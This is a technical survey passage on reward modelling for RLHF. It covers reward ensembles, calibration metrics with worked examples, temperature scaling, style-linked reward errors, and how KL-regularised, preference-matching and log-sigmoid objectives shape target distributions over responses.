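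Halpern and colleagues reverse the usual treatment of noise by assuming that each annotator has a fixed preference for every pair, so all disagreement reflects differences between people. If people waver, the ensemble will contain factions that do not exist. It also does not recover the real factions. Suppose people split evenly between A and B, and also between C and D. The people who prefer A may be the ones who prefer C or the ones who prefer D, and the pooled shares are the same in both cases.

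Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble with a number of reward functions proportional to 1/ε is enough, however large the population. This is because if we draw k people at random and weight their reward functions equally, the expected squared error for any pair is at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. The theorem guarantees only that a small ensemble exists, and finding a perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known preference shares.

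There is also a proof that an ensemble can drop reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often, though the guarantee is loose. If an ensemble with a typical error of 1 percentage point drops every function whose disagreement rate exceeds five times the lowest possible rate plus 6 points, its typical error is only guaranteed to stay at or below 26 points.

The researchers add one reward model at a time, training each to correct the remaining error, and then readjust the weights. They built ensembles of eight reward models from Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using four datasets with several labels per comparison. Human annotators labelled three of the datasets, and the labels for the fourth came from other models' scores. On new prompts, two to four reward models were enough to get below the lowest error possible for a single deterministic reward, and the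 gains tapered off at around six.

That baseline is easy to beat because it treats a single reward as a unanimous vote for the response it ranks higher. On a pair where annotators split 70/30, the baseline's squared error is at least 0.09, whereas a Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 0.85 predicts the 70% share almost exactly. The experiment therefore does not show that ensembles predict preference shares better than an ordinary reward model's probabilities do.

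An ensemble offers several coherent sets of preferences to train on. When each reward model ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, the rankings differed noticeably within every ensemble, though least in the one trained on summaries of Reddit posts. Developers could train one language model per reward, then either let users choose one or select one at random for each request according to the ensemble's weights. Random selection preserves some variety across users, but it differs from training a single policy to reproduce preference shares, because each model is still optimized for its own reward.

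## Measuring whether a reward model is calibrated

A reward model's scores imply a choice probability for every pair of responses. With τ = 1, for example, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a response scoring 2.2 higher will win 90% of the time. A reward model is calibrated if these predictions match how often people choose each response. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while calibration also depends on the size of the difference.

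### Four measures on ten comparisons

Suppose a developer tests a reward model on ten comparisons held out from training. In five of them, the scores differ by 0.41, which implies a 60% chance that people choose the higher-scoring response. In the other five, the scores differ by 2.20, which implies a 90% chance. People chose the higher-scoring response in three of the first five comparisons and four of the second five.

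A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the predicted probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. This diagram has two points, at (60%, 60%) and (90%, 80%). The second lies below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident about those pairs.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It groups predictions into bins, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed share in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the comparisons:

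0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| + 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.80| = 0.05.

The other two measures need no bins. Let p be the probability the model assigned to the response people chose. Log loss is the average of −ln p, the same quantity that Bradley-Terry training minimises, and the Brier score is the average of (1 − p)². A choice assigned a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the log loss total and 0.01 to the Brier total, while a choice assigned 10% adds 2.30 and 0.81. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate it, but the Brier score cannot exceed 1.

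The table compares the original scores with two alternatives. One triples every score, which raises the predictions to 77% and 99.9%. The other gives every pair the same score difference, 0.85, so every prediction is 70%.

| | Original scores | Scores tripled | Same difference for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.61 | 1.03 | 0.61 |
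| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.234 | 0.210 |

Tripling the scores leaves accuracy unchanged and makes the other measures worse. The last column has a perfect ECE because people agreed with the model in seven of the ten comparisons, even though its scores do not distinguish close pairs from clear ones. A low ECE is therefore not very informative without a measure such as log loss.

Ten comparisons are far too few to test calibration. Even if the 60% and 90% predictions were exactly right, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.14 in samples of this size. With 1,000 comparisons, the average would be about 0.014.

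The measurement also depends on the order in which a dataset lists the responses. If the chosen response always comes first, the first response wins 100% of the time, whatever the model predicts. The example avoids this by tracking the higher-scoring response. *RewardUQ* instead enters each pair in both orders. Zhou and Biyik's data always list the preferred option second, and their reliability diagrams show only half of the probability range.

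### What the labels can and cannot test

A single label cannot confirm or refute a prediction of 70%, because either choice is compatible with it. With one label per pair, developers can only check averages over groups of pairs, and these can hide large errors. Suppose a model predicts 70% for every pair in a group that is half mathematics and half poetry, and people choose the higher-scoring response 90% of the time in mathematics and 50% in poetry. The average is 70%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But the reward differences should be 2.20 for mathematics and 0 for poetry, and the model gives 0.85 for both.

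Checking each subject separately would reveal this error, but the same problem can occur within a subject. Collecting more labels per pair helps slowly, since with four labels the measured share favoring one response can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

Calibration against labels also differs from calibration against what people prefer. If people sometimes answer at random, a Bradley-Terry model that predicts their choices perfectly still understates large reward gaps, as in the earlier example with 10% random answers. A model can also be calibrated to labels that contain systematic mistakes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022) reports that crowdworkers, who were not expected to check facts, often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A model calibrated to those choices would give higher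 scores to responses with invented links.

### Tests on held-out comparisons

In an early calibration test of language reward models, Bai and colleagues grouped held-out comparisons by score difference and compared the accuracy in each group with the logistic curve. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied.

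The researchers used this result to interpret scores during reinforcement learning. If a new model's responses score 1 higher than an old model's, people similar to the crowdworkers should prefer the new responses about 73% of the time. They limited this claim to scores in the range they had tested. Their data also left out every comparison in which the crowdworker reported the weakest available preference, so the test does not cover near-ties.

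Other reward models with ordinary accuracy have much worse calibration. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) reports 72.3% accuracy and an ECE of 14.5% on data like the training data.

The broadest comparison comes from Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. They tested the Bradley-Terry reward models listed on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt has four responses and one is correct. They calculated the probability that each response is the best of the four, then pooled these probabilities into ten bins. For example, exponentiating rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0 and dividing each by the total gives the first response a 61% chance. The formula in their appendix omits the exponentials, which would give 67% and would not work for negative rewards, but this may be only a matter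 of notation.

Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two categories a small error can make a whole answer wrong, so confidence tracks correctness less closely. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 69.6% to 81.0% and then 90.9% as the ECE fell at each stage of training.

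The correlation is informative because low ECE does not require high accuracy on this benchmark. A model that gave every response a 25% chance of being correct would have an ECE of zero, since exactly one response in four is correct. The benchmark also uses an answer key rather than a range of human opinion. A model that correctly predicted a 60/40 split among people could look underconfident if the key always matched the majority opinion.

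Thies and colleagues also prove that good calibration on pairs does not guarantee good calibration on choices among three or more responses. In one example, all six rankings of three responses are equally likely. A model gives probability 1/3 to the order 1, 2, 3, the same to its reverse, and 1/12 to each of the other four. All its pairwise predictions are 50%, which is correct, but it gives response 2 only a 17% chance of coming first, when the true chance is 33%. A developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several responses should therefore test it on that task as well as on pairs.

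### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Developers can use temperature scaling to correct probabilities after training without changing the network. This method divides every score difference by the same positive number, T, chosen to minimise log loss on a separate set of comparisons. A T above 1 makes the predictions less confident. In the ten-comparison example, the best T is 1.54 for the original scores and 4.62 for the tripled ones. Both sets of scores then give the same predictions, 57% and 81%, with an ECE of 0.02. Some error remains because a single T cannot adjust the two groups independently.

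Temperature scaling never changes which response scores higher, so accuracy stays the same. It also preserves the ratio between any two reward differences, so a developer who already tunes the KL coefficient β can reach the same targets without it, though scaling does give the reward a more meaningful unit.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and predicts

σ(a × score difference + b).

Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. A nonzero b can be awkward for pairs, because with b = 0.2, two responses with equal scores would each have a 55% chance of beating the other. It makes more sense when the formula predicts whether the model's choice is correct, since a model can be right more than half the time even on pairs with tiny score differences.

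Scaling is especially useful when scores are not log-odds. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 186,000 exchanges between users and chatbots. A language model graded each user's reaction from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction), and the reward is the expected grade. If the rewards were log-odds, a difference of 0.2 would mean a 55% chance of being right. But the reward model was right on 87% of the test pairs with differences above 0.2, which made up about half of all test pairs.

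Peng and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on half of the normal-difficulty pairs in RM-Bench and tested it on the other half. The ECE was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. Both halves came from the same benchmark, so this tests calibration under ideal conditions.

Temperature scaling can also show whether a training method improves the model's probabilities or only rescales its rewards. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced hard labels, which treat the chosen response as certain to win, with targets between 90.5% and 99.5%. These targets keep the ideal reward gap finite. For example, a target of 96% corresponds to a gap of 3.2.

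One experiment compared 60 small reward models trained with five objectives. Some models received targets matched to individual pairs, some the same targets shuffled among pairs from the same source, and some the average target for each source. Compared with hard labels, soft targets shrank the average score difference by 7 to 22%, while accuracy stayed within one percentage point. Matched targets shrank the score difference least under every objective.

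Lin and colleagues then fitted a separate temperature for each model on 11,026 comparisons and tested it on 11,535 comparisons with different prompts. Most of the apparent differences disappeared. For models trained with the Bradley-Terry objective, log loss was 0.514 with hard labels, 0.513 with matched targets, and 0.515 with both shuffled and average targets. Matched targets did slightly better than shuffled ones under all five objectives, but the confidence intervals for these differences included zero. Preserving larger score differences therefore did not clearly improve the predictions.

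Under APLOT, an objective that adjusts the required score difference for each pair, average targets made scores less sensitive to edits such as added headings, even after the researchers rescaled the hard-label model to match. This remaining reduction was small, about 2 to 3% of a typical score difference.

### When the policy produces different responses

A fitted temperature depends on the responses used to fit it. Suppose people agree with the reward model 88% of the time when two ordinary responses differ by 2 in score, as the logistic curve predicts. The best temperature is then 1. Training later moves the policy (the language model being trained) towards long, confident answers, and people agree with the reward model only 60% of the time when two of these answers differ by 2 in score. The old temperature still predicts 88% agreement, but the new responses need a temperature of 4.9.

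Temperature scaling cannot always calibrate a reward model. Peng and colleagues report that a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model was right on 88.9% of RM-Bench's easy pairs, 71.9% of its normal pairs and 42.1% of its hard pairs, which test whether style and length mislead the model. On the hard pairs, the higher-scoring response was wrong more often than right. Temperature scaling cannot correct this because it always gives the higher-scoring response at least a 50% chance of being the better one.

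Bai and colleagues found significant failures when reinforcement learning pushed scores far above the tested range. Their reward models were also less accurate when both responses had high scores. Good responses may be harder to tell apart, there were fewer of them in the training data, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. In one handwritten test, the reward models scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of American elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". The training data contained only responses written by models, so this example was probably unlike those the reward models had learned to score.

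A reward model can stay calibrated as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct, then checked all 25,600 answers from each training run against an answer key withheld from the judge. The judge's ECE was 0.074 and its Brier score was 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for a judge built on the same network that used ordinary softmax probabilities. The gap between reward and correctness stayed flat during training, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy.

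This is good evidence for tasks with an answer key. To run the same check on open-ended responses, developers would need new human comparisons of the current policy's outputs. Bai and colleagues collected such comparisons for about five weeks, updating the deployed models roughly weekly, partly to keep the reward model trained on the kind of outputs the policy was producing.

### Errors linked to style

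Grouping pairs by a feature that might mislead the model can also reveal hidden errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 responses to exaggerate it, then rewrote them again without it, so that both versions were rewrites. Three people judged each pair.

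Four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The paper calls this rate "miscalibration", but it differs from ECE. If people split 60/40 on every pair, a model that always predicts the majority choice with 99% confidence has zero miscalibration by the paper's definition but an ECE of 0.39.

The training data seems to be part of the cause. In a sample of the four reward models' training data, people chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two responses had one. A reward model can learn from this to favour lists even where they do not help. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

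To reduce these errors, Bharadwaj and colleagues took rejected responses, added one of the features, and trained the reward models to rank the result below the response people had chosen. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, while overall scores on RewardBench barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before this training, the models had favored lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so training against these features overcorrected.

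### Learning preference strength from response times

All these checks use only people's choices. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) adds information about preference strength during training. People often decide faster when their preference is stronger, so the method ranks comparisons by response time. It ranks each person's comparisons separately because some people are faster than others.

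The method then applies the Plackett-Luce model to the comparisons themselves, using the score difference in favour of the chosen response as each comparison's strength. It adds an imaginary comparison with a difference of 0 at the bottom of every ranking, which pushes the differences for real choices above 0. Suppose one person makes three choices in 1, 2 and 4 seconds. If the score differences are 2, 1 and 0.5, the observed ranking has probability

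7.39/12.76 × 2.72/5.37 × 1.65/2.65 = 0.18.

If the differences are 0.5, 1 and 2 instead, the probability falls to 0.03. An ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would treat the two cases as equally good, because both have the same three differences and all three choices have the right sign. When a ranking has only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

The method needs only the order of the response times, and assumes that within each group a faster answer means a stronger preference. This assumption can fail when, for example, people quickly spot a spelling mistake they barely care about. The ranking loss also does not require the logistic curve to turn score differences into correct choice probabilities, so its scores would still need a calibration check.

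Kaufmann and colleagues measure success with the Pearson distance correlation, which compares the absolute differences in true reward with those in predicted reward. In the toy example, true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 have differences of 1, 1 and 2. Predicted rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0 are in the right order, but their differences are 0.1, 1.9 and 2, which gives a correlation of 0.54. Multiplying all the predictions by ten would not change the correlation, because it depends on the relative sizes of the differences and not on their scale. Computing the correlation exactly requires the true rewards, which real data do not include.

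In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model's results using 61 to 83% of the data. This held under several models of how people choose, although every simulation made response times informative about preference strength.

Real response times did not help when tested on MultiPref, where annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and explain their choices. The paper suggests that this extra work obscured the link between response time and preference strength. Using the annotators' own ratings of "slight" or "clear" improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

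Agreement among MultiPref's four annotators worked better. Ranking comparisons by agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry and matched Bradley-Terry's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several labels per pair, so using fewer pairs does not mean collecting fewer labels than with one label per pair.

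## Turning a reward into a target distribution over responses

For a given reward, reference model and KL coefficient, exactly one distribution over responses maximises the penalised objective. For a fixed prompt, that objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π0(y))],

where the sum runs over all responses y. Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), both terms fit inside one logarithm:

J(π) = −β × Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / [π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)]).

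The expression in the last square brackets would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. It adds up to some other number, Z, so dividing it by Z gives the distribution

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

Training cannot change Z, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π* is the only optimum, and raising the objective means reducing the divergence from π*. This divergence differs from the penalty, which measures the divergence from π0.

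In the toy example at β = 1, the three responses have weights 0.2 × 7.39, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.5 × 1. Dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the target distribution (0.53, 0.29, 0.18), and the highest score is ln 2.79, or 1.027. The moderate shift to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) scored 1.025 because its divergence from the target is 0.002. A model that always answers A has a divergence of 0.64 and scores 0.39.

### Small reward differences and large odds

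Z cancels when we compare two responses:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π0(A) / π0(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) uses this ratio to explain why trained models lose variety. The reward difference is divided by β and then exponentiated, so at β = 0.001 a difference of only 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. In the toy example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises A's share of the target from 53% to 99.99%.

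Responses with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other at every β. If two equally good answers start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.002, the target still favours the first by 100 to 1. Lowering β takes probability away from worse answers but doesn't change this ratio. A model that gives the same answer every time may therefore have learned exactly what the objective specified.

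As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of a good but rare response until its target probability matches that of a good and common one. In the example, the rarer answer needs an extra β ln 100, or about 4.6β. In their tests on language models and a model that designs molecules, this increased variety without lowering quality.

### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret training as Bayesian inference, with π0 as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The inference is variational because training searches the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to π*. Under this interpretation, the KL penalty turns reward maximisation into inference.

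To serve as a likelihood, exp(r/β) has to be the probability of some event. We use the same imaginary event as Hahami and colleagues, that a response is "optimal". Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so we first subtract the highest reward from all three, which leaves the target unchanged. A, B and C then have rewards of 0, −1 and −2, and at β = 1 they are "optimal" with probability 100%, 37% and 14%. If we drew responses from π0 and kept each one with its probability of being "optimal", we would keep 38% of them, and the kept responses would follow the target distribution.

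These percentages are a modelling choice. The noise model gives the probability that a person prefers A to B, which does not determine the probability that A is optimal. If developers assumed a probit curve, or that people sometimes answer at random, they would fit different rewards but still exponentiate them. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, accordingly calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood". *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) contrasts this construction with conditioning on an observed success.

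Korbak and colleagues acknowledge other ways to turn preferences into a distribution. For a hard rule, such as never cursing, a developer can set the probability of every response that breaks it to zero and keep the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Banning C this way would give (0.4, 0.6, 0).

One thought experiment does connect the exponential to the noise model. Suppose people pick their favourite from a huge batch of responses drawn from π0, following Luce's rule with τ = 1. They pick A 53% of the time, B 29% and C 18%, as in the standard target at β = 1. But this assumes that ten copies of a response are chosen ten times as often as one copy, which is as implausible here as it was for identical cups of coffee. It also fixes β at 1. Using β = 0.1 raises exp(r) to the tenth power, which amounts to conditioning on ten independent reports that a response is optimal, although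 nobody made any such report.

The Bayesian reading helps distinguish choosing the wrong target from choosing a good one and failing to reach it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the second failure when the reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. As β falls, the target approaches π0 restricted to valid answers, which keeps all their variety. But a network that cannot represent this target may get closest to it by repeating a single valid answer.

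Suppose π0 gives a valid answer half the time, and that answer is equally likely to be any of 100. One available model gives an invalid answer 5% of the time and otherwise gives each of the 100 valid answers equally often. Another always gives the same valid answer. The varied model scores higher on the penalised objective unless β is below about 0.01, where the repetitive one does.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β and that they have no explanation for Bai and colleagues' finding that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from π0. The formula for π* does produce this pattern in one simple case. If rewards under π0 follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the target's average reward exceeds π0's by s × √(2 × KL) at every β. But this result describes the targets for different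 values of β, and a model partway through training need not match any of them.

### Objections to the Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues hold that a model should not put all its probability on the best response, even if the reward is perfect. Critics answer that a model should usually give the output that looks best given its beliefs, and that choosing at random does not improve on this. If a user wants ten different drafts, developers can build that into the reward, for example by lowering a draft's reward the more it resembles earlier ones. Staying close to the reference model is then a crude way to get variety compared with writing the purpose of that variety into the reward.

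Critics and defenders of the Bayesian reading disagree partly about what a language model should be. Critics picture an agent that makes decisions, while defenders picture a model of text that people can query. Korbak and colleagues also point to practical benefits of keeping a full distribution. Developers can measure the model's uncertainty, and methods that draw on many possible outputs often beat taking the single most probable one.

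Defenders also argue that the reward is never perfect. Human writing already reflects much of what people know and value, so a reward that only adjusts this distribution is easier to get right than one that must define good behaviour from scratch. This reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on valuing variety. But protection against errors in the reward need not take the form exp(r/β). Some practitioners value the penalty mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. For that purpose, other limits on how fast a model changes might work as well.

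A further objection concerns agents that act in a world they do not control, such as those that query a search engine. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that yields 3 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.3. If both options start out equally likely and β = 1, conditioning on "optimal" outcomes gives the gamble a probability of 52%, because it also makes good luck more likely. As *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* explains, practical methods avoid this by holding the environment's behaviour fixed and optimising only the agent's choices. This lowers the gamble's probability to 33%, but the result is no longer the exact Bayesian posterior.

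### Three targets from the same rewards

If the exponential likelihood is a choice, developers can replace it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes preference matching, which drops π0 and makes each response's probability proportional to exp(r). *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) keeps π0 but conditions on a person preferring the response to a chosen reference response. The table uses B as the reference.

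| Target | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, β = 1 | 0.53, 0.29, 0.18 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Preference matching | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.58 | 0.60 |
| Conditioning on "preferred to B" | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 1.03 | 0.08 |

The standard target has the highest average reward of any distribution at the same distance from π0. It suits a developer who trusts the reward as a measure of value and wants to keep what π0 has learned.

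Preference matching gives each of the three responses a probability equal to the share of people who would choose it if they saw one copy of each. It suits questions of opinion, and Xiao and colleagues propose it only for questions with no single correct answer. On the question about the sky, the model would dodge 9% of the time because 9% of people would pick the dodge, which helps nobody. Preference matching has the highest average reward in the table only because it ignores π0, which favours C.

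Conditioning on a comparison gives the distribution you would get by drawing responses from π0, showing each one to a person alongside B, and keeping those the person prefers. It suits a developer who wants responses to meet a certain standard and sees less value in improving those already well above it. Here the noise model determines the likelihood, but not the choice of B.

### Preference matching

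Xiao and colleagues derive the penalty that leads to their target. They replace the KL term with an unknown function R of a response's probability and maximise the sum of π_i × (r_i + R(π_i)), subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the optimum, the slope is the same for every response:

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) = constant.

If the optimum is to be proportional to exp(r), then r_i must equal ln π_i plus a constant. The terms with R are the derivative of π × R(π), so this derivative has to equal −ln π plus a constant. Integrating and dividing by π gives

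R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constants do not affect which model is best. The average of −ln π is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, so preference matching maximises average reward plus entropy. The entropy has a weight of 1 because any other weight would make the model's choices more or less decisive than people's.

The KL penalty fails this test even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. At β = 1, the odds between two responses in the standard target are the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer one to the other. Suppose 70% of people prefer Y to X, but π0 gives X 99 times the probability of Y. The trained model then produces X 98% of the time. As Y's probability under π0 approaches zero, so does its probability in the target, whatever people prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse, and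 show that replacing KL with other divergences of the same family does not prevent it.

Small values of β cause a different kind of collapse, in which the majority's preference drowns out the minority's. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that when π0 is neutral between two responses, the target's odds are people's preference odds raised to the power 1/β. They report that developers typically use β between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of people prefer one response, β = 0.1 turns odds of 4 to 1 into about a million to 1. In the example with X and Y, the reference model's bias outweighs people's preferences at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the majority's preference overcomes π0 and Y gets 98%.

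Slocum and colleagues address both problems by splitting the KL penalty in two. One coefficient, α, rewards entropy, while β penalises responses that are improbable under π0. The target is then proportional to

π0(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α).

Setting α = β gives the standard target, and setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives preference matching. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the toy target is (0.65, 0.25, 0.10), which is close to preference matching but still slightly influenced by π0.

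In experiments that trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF, settings between the standard target and full matching worked best. Slocum and colleagues suggest that favouring the majority can help by averaging out random errors in the labels. The benefit depends on whether labels vary because individuals are inconsistent or because people disagree, and pooled comparisons cannot distinguish the two. If everyone slightly prefers A but often picks B by mistake, favouring the majority corrects the mistakes, but if 30% of people firmly prefer B, it suppresses their preference.

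Full preference matching has a more basic problem with text, because almost every possible string of tokens is nonsense, and without π0 each one counts as much as a sensible reply before the reward is applied. Meta's OPT model has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so for one good response to get half the probability against all 100-token strings, its reward would have to exceed theirs by about 1,080. When Xiao and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version with full preference matching, it failed to produce natural text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it was choosing among at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training.

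Their solution applies the entropy term only where π0's probability is above a threshold and uses the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They then measured how far each language model's odds between two responses were from the reward model's. The average divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

These are improvements of 29% and 41%, but the match is still poor. A divergence of 2.23 is what a language model would get by always giving a response that the reward model predicts only 11% of people would choose, and 1.57 corresponds to 21%. Standard training barely changed Llama 2 at this setting, with a KL of 0.01 from the reference model, so its 2.23 probably reflects the reference model more than the training. The new method also more than doubled the length of responses, from 108 to 254 tokens. The divergence compares the language model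 with the reward model, not directly with people.

Entropy is also a weak substitute for π0 because it spreads probability without favouring the kinds of text on which the reward model is reliable. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models to summarise texts using reward plus an entropy bonus, which they divided by response length to stop models from rambling. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised at every entropy setting and ended up no better than before reinforcement learning, even at learning rates 10 to 20 times lower than one at which KL-penalised training was stable. The smallest model trained well at a low learning rate, but did about as well without the entropy bonus. Each result comes from a single run, and because of the division by length, the training target is not exactly exp(r).

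### Conditioning on a comparison

Wang and colleagues condition on the event G that a response is "good". By Bayes' rule, the distribution of good responses is proportional to π0(y) × P(G | y). Penalised training on a score u with β = 1 has a target distribution proportional to π0(y) × exp(u(y)), so the two distributions are the same if u is the logarithm of P(G | y).

They call a response good if a person would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of this, so the score is

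u(y) = ln σ(r(y) − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reference response's reward. With B as the reference, A, B and C are good with probability 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. Multiplying by π0 and rescaling gives the 0.34, 0.35 and 0.31 in the table.

The transform matters most for responses that are already good. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Their odds of winning are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, so training on the raw reward at β = 1 multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. The log-sigmoid score multiplies it by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell such responses apart. If they are right, training on the raw reward makes large changes based on noise.

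Below the reference, the score falls almost as fast as the reward, and above it the score levels off. At β = 1, a response can gain at most a factor of two over the reference response, because the probability of being good rises only from 50% to 100%. Lowering β strengthens the shift. At β = 0.1, the toy target gives A a probability of 97%, but the distribution no longer comes from conditioning on a single comparison.

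The reference reward has to come from the same prompt because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. That constant does not affect the standard target, but it would change a log-sigmoid score. Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid transform with a fixed reference reward of zero did worse than the raw reward. Subtracting a reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected from the formula for π*.

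*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) makes a related proposal, but its reward is the probability of beating the reference, without the logarithm, averaged over several reference responses. This reward stays between 0 and 1 and levels off at both ends. Responses that are 10 and 20 below the reference both score about 0, while their log-sigmoid scores are about −10 and −20. The bounded reward therefore provides little incentive to improve a terrible response to a merely bad one. With β = 1 and B as the reference, the bounded reward gives a toy target of 0.27, 0.32, 0.42, which is even closer to π0.

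### Adding rewards to require several qualities

The log-sigmoid score also changes what it means to add rewards. Developers who want a model to be helpful and harmless often train a reward model for each quality and add the two scores. Suppose one response beats its reference 90% of the time on each quality, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Adding raw rewards multiplies the odds, and 9 × 9 and 0.82 × 99 are both about 81, so the two responses get the same total reward because the second's high harmlessness score offsets a helpfulness score below the reference's.

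Adding log probabilities multiplies the probabilities, so the sum acts as a logical "and". The first response is good on both counts with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the second with probability 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45. Other things being equal, the target distribution makes the first response 1.8 times as likely as the second.

This requires judgements of the two qualities to be independent for a given response, which they may not be. If half the raters notice a dangerous error and mark the response down on both qualities, while the other half approve of it on both, the chance that a rater finds it good on both is 50%, but the formula gives 25%. Separate comparisons on each quality cannot show whether this happens.

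Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small PaLM 2 model, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and reward models with 220 million parameters. For harmlessness, the reference was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the reward among the starting model's responses. When the model was trained for helpfulness or harmlessness alone, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every distance from the starting model.

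Two larger models judged the responses used to compute these win rates. One had been trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. The other, a PaLM 2 model prompted to pick the better response, agreed with it. The transform also reduced two patterns that raw rewards had encouraged: formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a therapist, doctor or other professional.

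The experiments on both qualities together also included best-of-n with up to 191 responses. The transform cannot affect best-of-n with a single reward, since it preserves the order of the scores, but it can change which response has the highest sum of two rewards. The transformed sum more often produced responses that beat the starting model's median on both qualities. It also did better in reinforcement learning that stayed close to the starting model, where there is little room to exploit errors in the reward. The advantage in these cases therefore seems to come from requiring both qualities. Further from the starting model, the gap widened as raw rewards led to more reward hacking.

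## How reward errors change the target and what is trained on it

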